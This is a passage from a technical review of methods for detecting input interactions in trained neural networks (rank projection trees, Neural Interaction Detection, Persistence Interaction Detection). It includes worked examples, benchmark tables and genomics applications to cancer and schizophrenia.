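A tree with L steps has (2B)^L leaves. With B = 2 and two hidden layers (L = 3), the tree has 4³ = 64 leaves, so at most 64 different inputs can appear in it, however many the network has. Warrell and colleagues trained a network with 754 inputs and hidden layers of 400 and 100 units. A network of that size has about 30 million paths, and the tree uses 64 of them.

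These numbers also limit the size of the sets. A node just above the inputs has four leaves, two for each set, so each set contains at most two inputs. The limit is eight inputs per set one layer higher and 32 at the root. A set is smaller than its limit only when the same input appears in it more than once. Suppose three inputs all have large positive weights into one first-layer unit. The unit's positive set can contain only two of them, so the tree can't report the triple there. All three might appear in a set of up to eight one layer up, but the tree doesn't distinguish them from the other members.

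Splitting the inputs by sign can also separate inputs that interact. In ReLU(x1 − x2), x1 and x2 interact, but x1 goes into the unit's positive set and x2 into its negative set, so neither set contains the pair. Olden and Jackson's opposite-sign criterion picks out exactly such pairs. To find them in the tree, an analyst would have to combine the two sets at each node.

The root's sets are the weakest candidates for interactions. Two inputs in a root set may share no hidden unit, in which case the proposition of Tsang and colleagues rules out an interaction between them. Inputs in a hidden unit's set do share one, as long as the weights along the paths are not zero.

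A greedy search builds the tree, so it can also miss the strongest path to an input. Rescaling a hidden unit can change which units the tree keeps.

How much a partial trace misses depends on the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a small example, in which language models tried to work out from image classifiers' weights what each classifier recognized. In one session, a language model used only 10 to 18 of the 78 hidden units in an aerial-image classifier to estimate how features affected the outputs. A recalculation with all 78 confirmed the top output in three of its four claims. In one of those three, the model correctly linked a green feature to output 4 but misread what the output meant, calling it "frog" when it stood for trees.

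### Other scores in place of the weights

Warrell and colleagues designed the tree to work with any scoring function. They mention gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, scores from perturbing a unit, and scores that compare a unit's activity with a reference value. In their experiments they used only the weights, and they left a comparison of ranking functions to future work.

Ranking the connections between adjacent layers by gradient instead of weight would change very little. The gradient of a unit with respect to a unit just below it is the weight between them times the slope of the upper unit's activation function, and that slope is the same for all the upper unit's incoming connections. The slope of a ReLU or sigmoid is never negative, so gradients and weights give the same order unless the slope is zero, in which case all the gradients tie. Gradients could give a different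 ranking only if the ranking function skipped layers, which the definition allows, or if the analyst averaged over cases before multiplying along a path.

Multiplying each weight by the lower unit's activity does change the ranking. For the case x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 0, x4 = 1, the scores at h1 are 2.0 for x1, −1.5 for x2 and 0 for the other two, so x2 ranks second by weight alone but last by this score. The score reflects the inputs' values in the data, so a large weight from an input that is always near zero counts for little. But the tree now depends on the case, and the analyst has to combine the trees or scores from many cases.

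### The cancer and schizophrenia networks

Warrell and colleagues tested the method, with B = 2, on networks for two kinds of cancer and for schizophrenia. The cancer data came from a project that analyzed the whole genomes of about 2,800 tumour samples. For skin melanoma and for esophageal adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the gullet, the networks had to predict whether inherited and acquired mutations occur together in a given gene. The data covered 718 known cancer genes and 43 input features, some of which described inherited variants in cancer genes and others the biology of the gene in question. An automated search chose the network sizes, which came to three hidden layers with between 285 and 941 hidden units. Five networks for each cancer reached precision and recall of 70 to 83 percent on test data. (Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share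 of true positives that the network finds.)

The schizophrenia data came from PsychENCODE, a consortium that studies gene activity in the human brain. The networks classified people as schizophrenia patients or controls using gene activity in postmortem tissue from the prefrontal cortex. The data were split in ten ways, each with 640 people for training and 70 for testing, half of them patients. The networks had two hidden layers, of 100 and 400 units, with sigmoid functions instead of ReLU. One version took the activity of 187 single genes as its inputs and classified 73.6 percent of the test cases correctly. The other took the average activity of 754 WGCNA modules and classified 66.1 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

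Warrell and colleagues chose the 187 genes and 754 modules by keeping those whose activity individually correlated most strongly with the diagnosis. This works against a search for interactions, because two genes that affect the disease only in combination may each have no correlation with it, and the filter would then remove them before training began. For example, if y is x1x2 and both inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, neither input correlates with y.

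### Rankings of single genes

The first experiment tested whether the tree picks out important single genes. Warrell and colleagues took the top 20 genes under each of the nine ways of combining leaf scores and compared their order with a "ground truth" order, based on the number of Google Scholar results for the gene together with the disease. They measured the distance between two orders by adding up how many places each gene moved and dividing by the largest possible total, so 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse.

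For n genes in random order, the expected total is (n² − 1)/3, which is 133 for 20 genes. The largest possible total is n²/2, or 200, so a random order has an expected distance of 133/200 = 0.665.

| Network | Lowest distance | Highest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.628 (average of absolute scores) | 0.710 (sum of signed scores) |
| Skin melanoma | 0.583 (average of absolute scores) | 0.632 (maximum of absolute scores) |
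| Esophageal adenocarcinoma | 0.603 (maximum of absolute scores) | 0.671 (minimum of signed scores) |

The best results are only modestly better than chance, and 7 of the 27 reported distances are worse. The distance of a single random order has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so even 0.583 would be unremarkable for one network. Averaging over several networks reduces that variation, but each of the lowest values is also the best of nine attempts. Warrell and colleagues conclude that the average and the maximum of the absolute scores seem to work best. The evidence for the maximum is weak, because it came first for esophageal cancer but last for melanoma.

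The comparison is weak because citation counts measure how much a gene has been studied, regardless of how much it matters to the disease. An important gene that nobody has studied has no citations.

### Groups of genes

The second and third experiments tested groups, using the schizophrenia networks whose inputs were modules. Warrell and colleagues extracted the positive and negative sets at every level of the tree and replaced each set of modules with the union of those modules' genes. For comparison, they built trees of the same shape with random rankings.

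They then looked for pathways from KEGG, a database of which genes work together in which biological processes, that were overrepresented in each set. At each level of the tree, they took the 20 pathways that turned up in the most sets and added up their citations in connection with schizophrenia:

| Tree nodes map to | Most modules in a set | Citations, rank projection tree | Citations, random tree |
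|---|---|---|---|
| the output | 32 | 65,000 | 53,000 |
| the hidden layer next to the output | 8 | 82,000 | 54,000 |
| the hidden layer next to the inputs | 2 | 77,000 | 56,000 |
| the inputs | 1 | 73,000 | 72,000 |

The rank projection tree did better than the random tree at every level, but the difference is negligible for single modules. The larger differences for combinations of modules are encouraging, because the method is meant to find groups. The random tree is also harder to beat than it may seem, since it draws from modules that already correlate with the diagnosis. But the totals count citations, so a few famous pathways could account for much of the difference.

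The third experiment used a better standard, a list of 321 genes with a likely genetic link to schizophrenia. How well known a gene was did not directly affect whether it made the list. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive functional genomic resource and integrative model for the human brain*, started from 142 regions of the genome where DNA differs between people with and without the disease. They linked these regions to genes using several kinds of evidence, such as physical contact between stretches of DNA and the effect of a variant on a gene's activity. This gave 1,111 candidate genes, and 321 of them had support from at least three kinds of evidence.

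For each set, Warrell and colleagues calculated how unlikely it was to contain so many of the 321 genes by chance. The sets from the rank projection tree were significantly more enriched than those from random trees at all levels (p = 0.012 at the output and below 0.0001 elsewhere), and enrichment was again strongest in the hidden layer next to the output. At the input level, they also ranked modules by the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to each module, but this ranking was not significantly better than the random tree (p = 0.78).

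This is the strongest evidence for the method, though the p-values are probably too small because the significance test assumes independent values. The sets from one tree overlap heavily and can even be identical when two nodes map to the same unit. The comparison with gradients concerns only the choice of modules, not their grouping, because every set at the level of the inputs is a single module.

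The random trees also differ from the rank projection tree both in which modules they pick and in how they group them. The rank projection tree was better for single modules in the third experiment, so good choices of modules may explain some or all of its advantage for groups. A stricter control would keep the modules the tree picked and shuffle them among its sets. If the original sets still did better than the shuffled ones, the grouping itself would carry information.

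Even that would not show that the members of a set interact, because genes from one pathway can contribute to a prediction additively, and a tree that grouped them would still do well in both experiments. Warrell and colleagues did not test any set for non-additivity, either in the network's function or in the data.

A gene can also contribute to the prediction without being a cause of the disease. Golov, Kondratyev and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Approaches for Identifying the Molecular Background of Schizophrenia*, note that a PsychENCODE comparison found different levels of transcripts from at least 5,000 genes in patients' brains, about a quarter of all those that brain cells produce. They think that most of these differences are not genetic, and mention psychiatric drugs as a possible source. A network that learns to recognize patients from brain tissue may therefore partly be detecting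 the effects of their medication. The enrichment for the 321 genes suggests that the trees found more than these effects, but it doesn't show how much more.

### The PsychENCODE brain model

Wang and colleagues, whose team included Warrell and Gerstein, used almost the same trace in a much larger project. Their model, the Deep Structured Phenotype Network (DSPN), links genetic variants to gene activity, then to groups of genes, and finally to psychiatric disorders and other traits. It is a kind of Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the joint probabilities of its units and can fill in missing values in any layer. It scored 22.9 percentage points above chance when predicting disorders. Logistic regression, which adds up the effects of its inputs without interactions, scored 9.3 points above chance using gene activity data. Wang and colleagues say the gain may reflect nonlinear interactions,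 but the comparison doesn't show which genes are involved.

To find the modules behind a prediction, they started at the unit for a disorder and kept the two strongest positive and two strongest negative connections at each unit on the way down. This matches a rank projection tree with B = 2, except that the sign of each step comes from the weight itself. A path is positive if it contains an even number of negative weights, and a module has positive priority if at least one positive path connects it to the disorder. This change removes the false "negative" labels. In the example network, where all the weights are zero or positive, every kept path is positive, so all four inputs are labeled positive.

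Each hidden unit along the best path from a prioritized module defines a group, which contains all the modules that reach the unit through kept connections with the same overall sign as that path. In the example network, this gives {1,2} at h1 and {3,4} at h2. At g1 it gives {1,2,3,4}, which is not an interaction. Modules 3 and 4 are included because g1's second-strongest connection leads to h2, even though that connection's weight is only 0.2.

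The best path is the one with the best ranks, but ranks don't show how large the differences between weights are. From x3, the path through h2 and g1 has ranks 1, 2 and 1, counting from the output, and the path through h2 and g2 has ranks 2, 1 and 1. Both total 4, but the product of the weights is 0.2 for the first path and 0.6 for the second.

For each disorder, the method selected about 180 from 5,024 modules and the groups built from them. Those for schizophrenia were enriched for genetic variants associated with the disease and included genes for signalling between neurons, such as GRIN1, and immune genes such as C4A. Across disorders, the leading themes were immune processes, synaptic activity and RNA splicing. Wang and colleagues point out that these themes agree with more disease-focused analyses from the same consortium. The results support the choice of modules but, like the earlier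 experiments, do not test whether the modules in a group interact.

Warrell and colleagues planned to study the effect of B, other ways of forming the positive and negative sets, and more types of cancer. The Gerstein Lab's summary of its later work, *Gerstein's lab experience in analyzing transcriptome and epigenome datasets*, lists the DSPN and a 2024 successor but does not mention rank projection trees.

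*GenNet framework* describes a related use of weights that avoids the problem of unnamed hidden units. The layers of its schizophrenia network follow the KEGG database, so each hidden unit stands for a known pathway and receives connections only from the genes or smaller pathways that belong to it. The learned weights determine each pathway's share of the prediction, starting at the output and working outward. The network had an AUC of 0.68, so it gave a random patient a higher score than a random control 68 percent of the time. Pathways for human diseases had the largest share, 30.8 percent, and the single pathway for papillomavirus infection had 11.7 percent. The papillomavirus result is weak evidence about the virus because the genes in an infection pathway also have other functions. Because the database fixes the groups before training, the weights can only rank known pathways, whereas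 a rank projection tree can also group genes that no database has linked.

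## Scoring sets of inputs at each hidden unit: Neural Interaction Detection

A rank projection tree keeps the same number of connections at every unit and uses only the order of the weights, not their sizes. Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which Tsang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, does not need a fixed number of connections. It scores sets of inputs of every size at each unit of the first hidden layer and ranks them all in one list. A set's score at a unit is how strongly the set's inputs feed the unit multiplied by how strongly the unit can affect the output.

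### How much a unit can affect the output

NID starts at the output and multiplies the absolute values of the weights down to the first hidden layer. For a network with two hidden layers, the influence of first-layer unit j is

z_j = Σ_k |v_jk w_k|,

where v_jk is the weight from unit j to unit k in the second layer, and w_k is the weight from unit k to the output. This is the older sum of absolute path products, except that it stops at the first hidden layer instead of continuing to the inputs. In the example network, the influences are 1.56 for h1, 0.8 for h2 and 0.4 for h3.

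The influence is an upper limit on the size of the unit's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the unit's value changes. The gradient adds up the same path products, but with their signs, so positive and negative products can cancel. Each product is also multiplied by the slopes of the nonlinear functions along its path, which are 0 or 1 for ReLU. The influence treats every slope as 1 and every product as positive, so it can't be smaller than the size of the gradient. Havrylenko and Heger (2022) note in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* that the same argument applies to the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, whose slopes never exceed 1.

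The limit is exact in the example network because the influences equal the coefficients of its reduced form. In a trained network, it can be far too high, because a unit's effects along different paths to the output may cancel.

### Ranking the sets

At each first-layer unit, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Sort the unit's incoming weights by absolute value.
2. Take the two inputs with the largest weights as a candidate set, then the top three, and so on up to all p inputs.
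3. Multiply the unit's influence by the smallest absolute weight in the set. For a set I at unit j, the score is z_j × min |u_ij| over the inputs i in I, where u_ij is the weight from input i to the unit.

A set's final score is the sum of its scores over all the units where it was a candidate. The example network gives:

| Unit | Influence | Top two | Top three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
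| h1 | 1.56 | {1,2}: 1.56 × 1.5 = 2.34 | {1,2,3}: 1.56 × 0.1 = 0.156 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.8 | {3,4}: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | {1,3,4}: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.4 | {2,4}: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | {2,3,4}: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 |

The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} rank highest, as in the plain trace, but this method doesn't require choosing how many weights to keep. The next set, {1,2,3}, scores a quarter as much as {3,4}. All six sets with a positive score are interactions. Of the two sets that are not interactions, {1,2,3,4} scores zero and {1,2,4} is never a candidate.

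Each unit supplies only p − 1 candidates, so 30 inputs and 140 first-layer units give at most 4,060 sets, out of more than a billion possible ones. At any single unit, the shortcut finds the highest-scoring set of each size, because the inputs with the largest weights have the highest minimum weight of any set of that size. But a set's total over all units can be too low. At h3, for example, the top two inputs are x2 and x4, so the 0.04 from that unit is left out of the total for {3,4}. A unit also supplies only one candidate of each size, so the first layer needs at least as many units as there are separate interactions to find. Since that number is unknown, Tsang and colleagues make the layer large.

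Rescaling a hidden unit does not change the scores. If its incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the minimum doubles and the influence halves. The scales of the inputs still matter, so Havrylenko and Heger first scale all their numerical inputs to between −1 and 1.

An analyst who wants only pairs can score every pair at every unit, since there are just p(p − 1)/2 of them. For the example network, the scores are 2.34 for {1,2}, 0.68 for {3,4}, 0.236 for {1,3}, 0.196 for {2,3}, and 0.08 each for {1,4} and {2,4}. {1,3} ranks third here but is missing from the first ranking because x1 and x3 are not the top two inputs at any unit.

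### Why the smallest weight

Tsang and colleagues considered six ways to combine a set's weights: the maximum, the root mean square, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the minimum. They wanted a score that is zero if any weight in the set is zero, that never falls when a weight grows, and that reacts less to changes in the large weights than in the small ones. These requirements rule out the maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean. They compared the remaining three on networks trained on ten artificial functions, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions above its first false one.

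For two inputs, there is also a calculation that supports it. Take the unit ReLU(a1x1 + a2x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and find the quadratic function that fits it best. Only one term of the quadratic combines the two inputs, βx1x2, so the size of β measures the interaction. It is

|β| = (3/4) × (1 − m²/(5M²)) × m,

where m is the smaller and M the larger of |a1| and |a2|. Since m/M is at most 1, the factor in front of m always lies between 0.6 and 0.75. The interaction is therefore almost proportional to the smaller weight. With the weights 2.0 and 1.5, which x1 and x2 have at h1, |β| is 1.00. Doubling the larger weight raises it only to 1.09, whereas halving the smaller one cuts it to 0.55.

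The reason is easiest to see when one weight is much larger than the other. The sign of the input with the larger weight then nearly always determines whether the unit is on. The other input adds its small contribution when the unit is on and nothing when it is off. The interaction is this switching, so it cannot be larger than the small contribution.

The calculation assumes a bias of zero, and it does not extend to three inputs. The corresponding measure would be the coefficient of x1x2x3 in the best cubic fit to ReLU(a1x1 + a2x2 + a3x3), but that coefficient is zero for any weights. A ReLU equals half its argument plus half the argument's absolute value. The first term is linear, and the second stays the same when all three inputs change sign, while x1x2x3 changes sign, so neither term contributes to the coefficient. The three inputs still interact, so the case for using the minimum on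 larger sets rests on experiments.

### Larger sets against their subsets

Adding an input to a set cannot raise its minimum, so at a single unit a triple never scores higher than its highest-scoring pair. This is a drawback because a true three-way interaction makes its three pairs redundant and should replace them in the list.

Summing over units can correct this. Suppose three units each have an influence of 1, and their weights from x1, x2 and x3 are (1.0, 0.9, 0.8), (0.8, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.8, 1.0). The top pair is different at each unit, so each pair is a candidate only once and scores 0.9. The triple is a candidate at all three units and scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

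Tsang and colleagues prove a general but limited version of this. Suppose a set of d inputs is a candidate at every hidden unit where one of its subsets of d − 1 inputs is a candidate, and scores more than 1/d as much as that subset there. Then either the full set outranks at least one of those subsets, or at least one of them is not a candidate at any hidden unit. NID can delete any subset that ranks below a set containing it. In the example network, the condition fails at h1, where {1,2,3} scores 0.156, a fifteenth of the 2.34 for {1,2}. The pair still ranks far above the triple, which is more useful here because the triple depends on a weight of 0.1.

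### Where to stop reading the list

The scores have no natural threshold, so Tsang and colleagues use prediction error to choose one. They build an additive model of the form

c(x) = Σ g_i(x_i) + Σ g'_k(the inputs in the k-th set),

where the first sum has a small network for each input and the second has one for each of the top K sets. All the networks train together. K starts at zero and grows until the error on held-out validation data stops improving. In their experiments, they stopped as soon as the additive model predicted as well as the original network.

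This ties the list to the data, but a new term can reduce the error without capturing an interaction. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) tested FAST, another method that ranks pairs and also uses validation error to decide how many to keep. On artificial data with 50 inputs and three true pairs, FAST kept 20 pairs in every run, the maximum allowed. Most of its false pairs contained an input with a main effect, and the extra term helped fit the part of that effect the rest of the model had missed. NID's rule offers some protection against this because it stops at the original network's accuracy, but a poorly fitted main effect could still make the list longer.

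### How well it finds pairs

The ten artificial functions, F1 to F10, each have ten inputs and mix interactions of different orders. F5, for example, is

1/(1 + x1² + x2² + x3²) + √exp(x4 + x5) + |x6 + x7| + x8x9x10,

which contains the interactions {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7} and {8,9,10}. Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 cases from each function and trained ReLU networks with hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units, with a penalty on large weights. They then ranked all pairs, counting a pair as true if it belonged to any interaction. The main competitor was Additive Groves, the restricted-model test of Sorokina and colleagues. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the ten functions and for the two functions where the methods differ most:

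| Method | Average | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| NID, plain network | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| NID, with separate networks for main effects | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The first two methods fit quadratic models, which suit few of these functions. Without F5, NID's lead over Additive Groves would shrink from about 0.05 to between 0.01 and 0.02, so NID roughly matches Additive Groves on pairs, using a small fraction of the computation.

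A larger test had 1,000 inputs and 10,000 cases. Apart from main effects and noise, the outcome was the sum of the squares of five weighted sums, each with about 20 inputs. Every pair within a group of 20 interacts, which gives 5 × 190 = 950 true pairs. NID reached an AUC of 0.984, but there are 499,500 pairs in all, so an average of about 8,000 false pairs rank above a true one. A minority of badly placed true pairs may account for most of that average, but a user who reads the list from the top could still meet many false pairs. The test also suited NID, because a first-layer unit that learns one of the weighted sums puts all of its 190 pairs high in the ranking at once.

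Gao and Sun measured how many of the true pairs rank near the top of the list. They tested F1 to F10 and two other functions, using networks with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. NID placed 67 percent of the true pairs among its first 15, while a method based on second derivatives placed 94 percent among its first 15 on the same networks. AUC hides such differences because most false pairs are easy to rank low.

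They also found a weakness in the benchmark. Of its 104 true pairs, 38 are so weak that they account for less than 2 percent of the function's standard deviation, and nearly all such pairs come from splitting a larger interaction into pairs. Two more are not interactions at all in their version, where the inputs lie between 0 and 1. On that range, |x6 + x7| equals x6 + x7. Perfect recall is therefore an unreasonable goal, but these pairs do not explain NID's deficit, because the other method was scored against the same list.

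### How well it finds larger sets

To measure recall for sets of any size, Tsang and colleagues counted the true interactions that ranked above the first false one, ignoring subsets, and divided by the total number of true interactions. NID's recall was similar to that of Additive Groves at several noise levels, and NID ran orders of magnitude faster. Training the network takes almost all of NID's running time. When Havrylenko and Heger applied the pairwise variant to simulated insurance data, training took about 170 seconds and scoring took 1.2 seconds.

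Tsang's later thesis gives the individual rankings, which show what kinds of errors occur. For F5, NID's top three sets were {8,9,10}, {4,5} and {6,7}, all correct. It then listed {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2}, which are also interactions, but reached the cutoff without listing {1,2,3}, so it missed the joint effect of all three inputs. For F8, which contains the interactions {3,5,6} and {3,4,5,7}, NID ranked {3,4,5,7} second. In fourth place it listed {3,4,5,6,7}, which merges the two true sets and is not an interaction.

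Two comparisons with other methods give a less favourable picture of high-order detection. In the first, Tsang and colleagues simulated yes-or-no outcomes from products of two to five inputs, with 200 inputs in total, and compared NID with Shooter, a method that searches specifically for products. The test scored each order separately:

| Order | Precision, NID | Recall, NID | Precision, Shooter | Recall, Shooter |
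|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 21% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 91% | 19% | 96% | 96% |
| 4 | 60% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 73% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Each NID candidate at a unit contains the previous one, so sets of different orders tend to overlap in NID's output. The simulated products did not follow that pattern. Shooter also had an advantage because it used the fact that every interaction was a product. Even so, NID missed most of the terms, with a recall of 20 to 30 percent.

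In a second, independent comparison, *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues, 2025) simulated antibody sequences of 15 amino acids. Some sequences contained a planted combination of amino acids, which determined whether the antibody would bind to its target. The study tested how well seven detection methods recovered the combination. NID found planted pairs about as well as the others and ran at least ten times faster than most. When the combination had three members, methods based on random forests and logical rules ranked the triple first more often than NID did, though all the methods found pairs within it. NID's result on triples fits its scoring rule, under which a triple can outrank its pairs only if different units favour different pairs.

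### Pairs that share inputs

Tsang and colleagues report that NID makes one systematic error on functions such as x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3. Only the pairs interact in this function, but NID often returns {1,2,3} as a single interaction. The pairwise variant handles such functions well, often reaching an AUC of 1.

They leave open whether the fault lies with the algorithm or with the network, and a little algebra suggests that it can be both. The function can be rewritten as

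x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 = ½[(x1 + x2 + x3)² − x1² − x2² − x3²].

A network can approximate the first square with several ReLU units that all receive x1 + x2 + x3, each with a different bias. The three weights at each unit are equal, so {1,2,3} has the same minimum as any pair. The triple is a candidate at every one of these units, so its score includes the full sum over them, and no pair can get a higher score from them. Each unit on its own does contain a three-way interaction. These interactions almost cancel when the network adds the units up, but NID's score doesn't reflect this because it scores each unit separately and adds only positive numbers.

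Linked pairs can also produce a false pair. Havrylenko and Heger simulated two million insurance policies in which the expected number of claims depended on x4x5 and x5²x6, along with several main effects. These are the five highest scores:

| Pair | Score | True interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| {4,5} | 70.0 | yes |
| {5,6} | 37.3 | yes |
| {4,6} | 34.8 | no |
| {5,10} | 24.3 | no |
| {4,10} | 24.0 | no |

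The false pair {4,6} scores almost as high as the true pair {5,6}. Both x4 and x6 interact with x5, so a unit that serves both interactions has large weights from all three inputs, and the minimum for {4,6} is also large. The scores alone therefore cannot show which of the two pairs is real. Havrylenko and Heger wanted only the next interaction to add to an existing insurance model, so they added {4,5}, retrained the network to improve on the new model, and scored the pairs again. {5,6} then came first with 25.2, well ahead of {3,10} with 18.9, and {4,6} was no longer among the top five. Adding known interactions to the model one at a time appears to be a practical way to separate linked pairs, though each step requires training a new network.

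### Four real datasets

For real data, Tsang and colleagues could not check the sets against a known formula. They measured how much of the difference in test performance between a purely additive model and the original network the selected sets could recover:

| Task | Inputs | Sets kept (median) | Average order | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 99% |
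| Hourly bicycle rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 99% |
| Higgs boson events | 30 | 11 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Letters A–M versus N–Z | 16 | 1 | 16 | 101% |

The house price result is the most informative. Two of the 28 possible pairs recovered nearly all of the difference, and the top pair was longitude and latitude, as one would expect for land prices.

The letter result is weak evidence by comparison. Its single set contains all 16 inputs, so the additive model includes an unrestricted network and would almost certainly match the original. The middle rows have the same problem to a lesser degree. A network that receives five inputs can learn any interaction among them, so a set of five improves prediction even if only two of its members interact. The recovered difference shows that the selected sets contain the important interactions, but not that the sets are as small as they could be.

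### Interactions that form above the first layer

NID identifies combinations of inputs only at the first hidden layer, although the proposition about shared hidden units allows an interaction to form in any layer. Tsang and colleagues chose this restriction for speed and justify it by the results on F1 to F10.

Tsang later examined the second layer, using networks with four hidden layers of 100 units each and the test function x1x2 + x3x4. After setting weights below a threshold to zero, Tsang checked whether each unit that captured at least one of the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} mixed the two. When training penalized large weights, first-layer units tended to keep the pairs apart, but nearly all second-layer units mixed them at every threshold. Reading sets from the second layer would therefore have produced {1,2,3,4}, which is not an interaction. For ordinary networks in which every input connects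 to every first-layer unit, the first layer is the better place to look.

It is not always enough, as a very small network shows. Let x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), y = g.

The output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either is 0. This is the logical "and", a clear interaction. But h1 has a weight of zero from x2, and h2 has a weight of zero from x1. The smallest weight for {1,2} is therefore zero at both units, so NID gives the pair a score of zero. If training left weights of 0.01 instead of zero, the score would rise only to 0.02. A trace from g finds the pair immediately, because the two largest weights into g lead to h1 and h2, and from there to x1 and x2.

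Another network can compute the same function with a single hidden unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). In that network, {1,2} scores 1. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two inputs do not interact, since the network may combine them only in a later layer.

How often this matters depends on the architecture. It is certain to matter in networks such as GenNet's, where the wiring follows biological knowledge. If each first-layer unit receives only the variants of one gene, variants of different genes can be combined only in a later layer, so NID gives every combination of them a score of zero. Tsang and colleagues planned to extend the method to shared units in the intermediate layers.

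## Adding connections from strongest to weakest: Persistence Interaction Detection

Liu and colleagues presented Persistence Interaction Detection (PID) at NeurIPS in 2020. It can look for sets of inputs at any hidden layer, not only the first. PID rebuilds the network one connection at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. A set scores well if, for a long stretch of this process, its inputs are the only ones with a path to the output.

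The idea comes from persistent homology, a branch of topology in which an analyst views a shape at many levels of detail and trusts the features that last across a wide range of them. Rieck and colleagues had already applied it to networks in *Neural Persistence* (2018), where they sorted connections by absolute weight because larger weights suggest more influence. They used this ordering to measure the complexity of a network's layers, whereas PID uses it to score sets of inputs.

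### The birth and death of a set

In its basic form, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest one in the network, so that all connections have a strength between 0 and 1.
2. Remove all the connections, then lower a threshold from 1 to 0 and put each connection back when the threshold reaches its strength.
3. A set is born at the threshold where all its inputs, and no others, have a path to the output.
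4. The set dies at the threshold where another input joins it.
5. Its score, or persistence, is the gap between birth and death.

Dividing by the largest weight doesn't change the ranking, so this example keeps the original weights, which are easier to follow. By the time the threshold falls to 1.5, x1 and x2 are connected to h1, and h1 is connected to g1. At 1.0, the connection from g1 to y completes both paths, and {1,2} is born. At 0.6, the connection from g2 to y appears. Both x3 and x4 already have paths to g2 through h2, so they join at the same time. The set {1,2} dies, {1,2,3,4} replaces it, and {3,4} never appears. The basic procedure therefore misses the interaction {3,4} and produces {1,2,3,4}, which is not an interaction.

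Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in an example of their own, and solve it by generating candidates separately for each unit of a chosen hidden layer. A set is now born at a unit when its inputs, and no others, have a path to that unit and the unit has a path to the output. For the first hidden layer, this gives a short formula. Let q_j be the weakest link of the best path from unit j to the output, meaning the path whose weakest link is strongest. The gap for a set I at unit j is

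min(q_j, the smallest |u_ij| in I) − the largest |u_ij| outside I,

or zero if this is negative, in which case the set is never born. In the example network:

| Unit | Weakest link to y | Two inputs | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.0 | {1,2}: 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | {1,2,3}: 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| h2 | 0.6 | {3,4}: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | {1,3,4}: 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| h3 | 0.5 | {2,4}: 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | {2,3,4}: 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |

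Dividing the gaps by the largest weight, 2.0, gives 0.45 for {1,2}, 0.25 for {3,4} and 0.05 for each of the other four sets. The top two pairs are the same as in the plain trace and in NID.

A set's final score is calculated by raising its gap at each unit to a power p and adding the results. Liu and colleagues use p = 2 throughout, which turns 0.45 and 0.25 into 0.2025 and 0.0625. The order stays the same here, but squaring favours one long gap over several short ones. A set with a gap of 0.4 at one unit scores 0.16, while a set with a gap of 0.2 at each of three units scores 0.12.

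These scores follow the definition in the paper's main text. The pseudocode in its appendix, taken literally, gives every set a score of zero. At each threshold it rebuilds the sets from scratch and resets their births to the current threshold, so birth and death always coincide. It also adds inputs in numerical order, so when x1 joins x3 and x4 at h2, it goes through {1}, {1,3} and {1,3,4} and never records the death of {3,4}. A working program has to store when each set first appeared and compare each unit's current set with its previous one. It also needs a rule for the set of all inputs, which can never die because no inputs are left to join it. Setting its death at zero is the natural choice.

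### Computing the paths

To find out which paths exist at a given threshold, Liu and colleagues turn each layer's weights into a mask matrix, with a 1 for every connection at or above the threshold and a 0 for the rest. The product of the masks counts the surviving paths between two layers. At a threshold of 0.6 in original weights, the first-layer mask of the example network has these rows:

- h1: 1 1 0 0
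- h2: 0 0 1 1
- h3: 0 0 0 1

The second-layer mask has rows 1 0 0 for g1 and 0 1 0 for g2, and the output's mask is 1 1. Multiplying the output's mask by the second-layer mask gives 1 1 0, so h1 and h2 have a path to y but h3 does not. The candidates at this threshold are therefore {1,2} at h1 and {3,4} at h2. For units in layer l, the upper product should contain only the masks above that layer, and the lower product should include the layer's own mask. The formula in the paper puts this split one layer too low.

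The stated running time is proportional to N × d × p_l, where N is the number of weights, d the number of inputs and p_l the number of units in the chosen layer. For a network with ten inputs and hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units, choosing the first hidden layer gives 22,620 × 10 × 140, or about 32 million steps. This formula excludes the work of multiplying the masks again at every threshold. Ignoring weights below some fraction of the largest can save time, though Liu and colleagues did not do so in their experiments.

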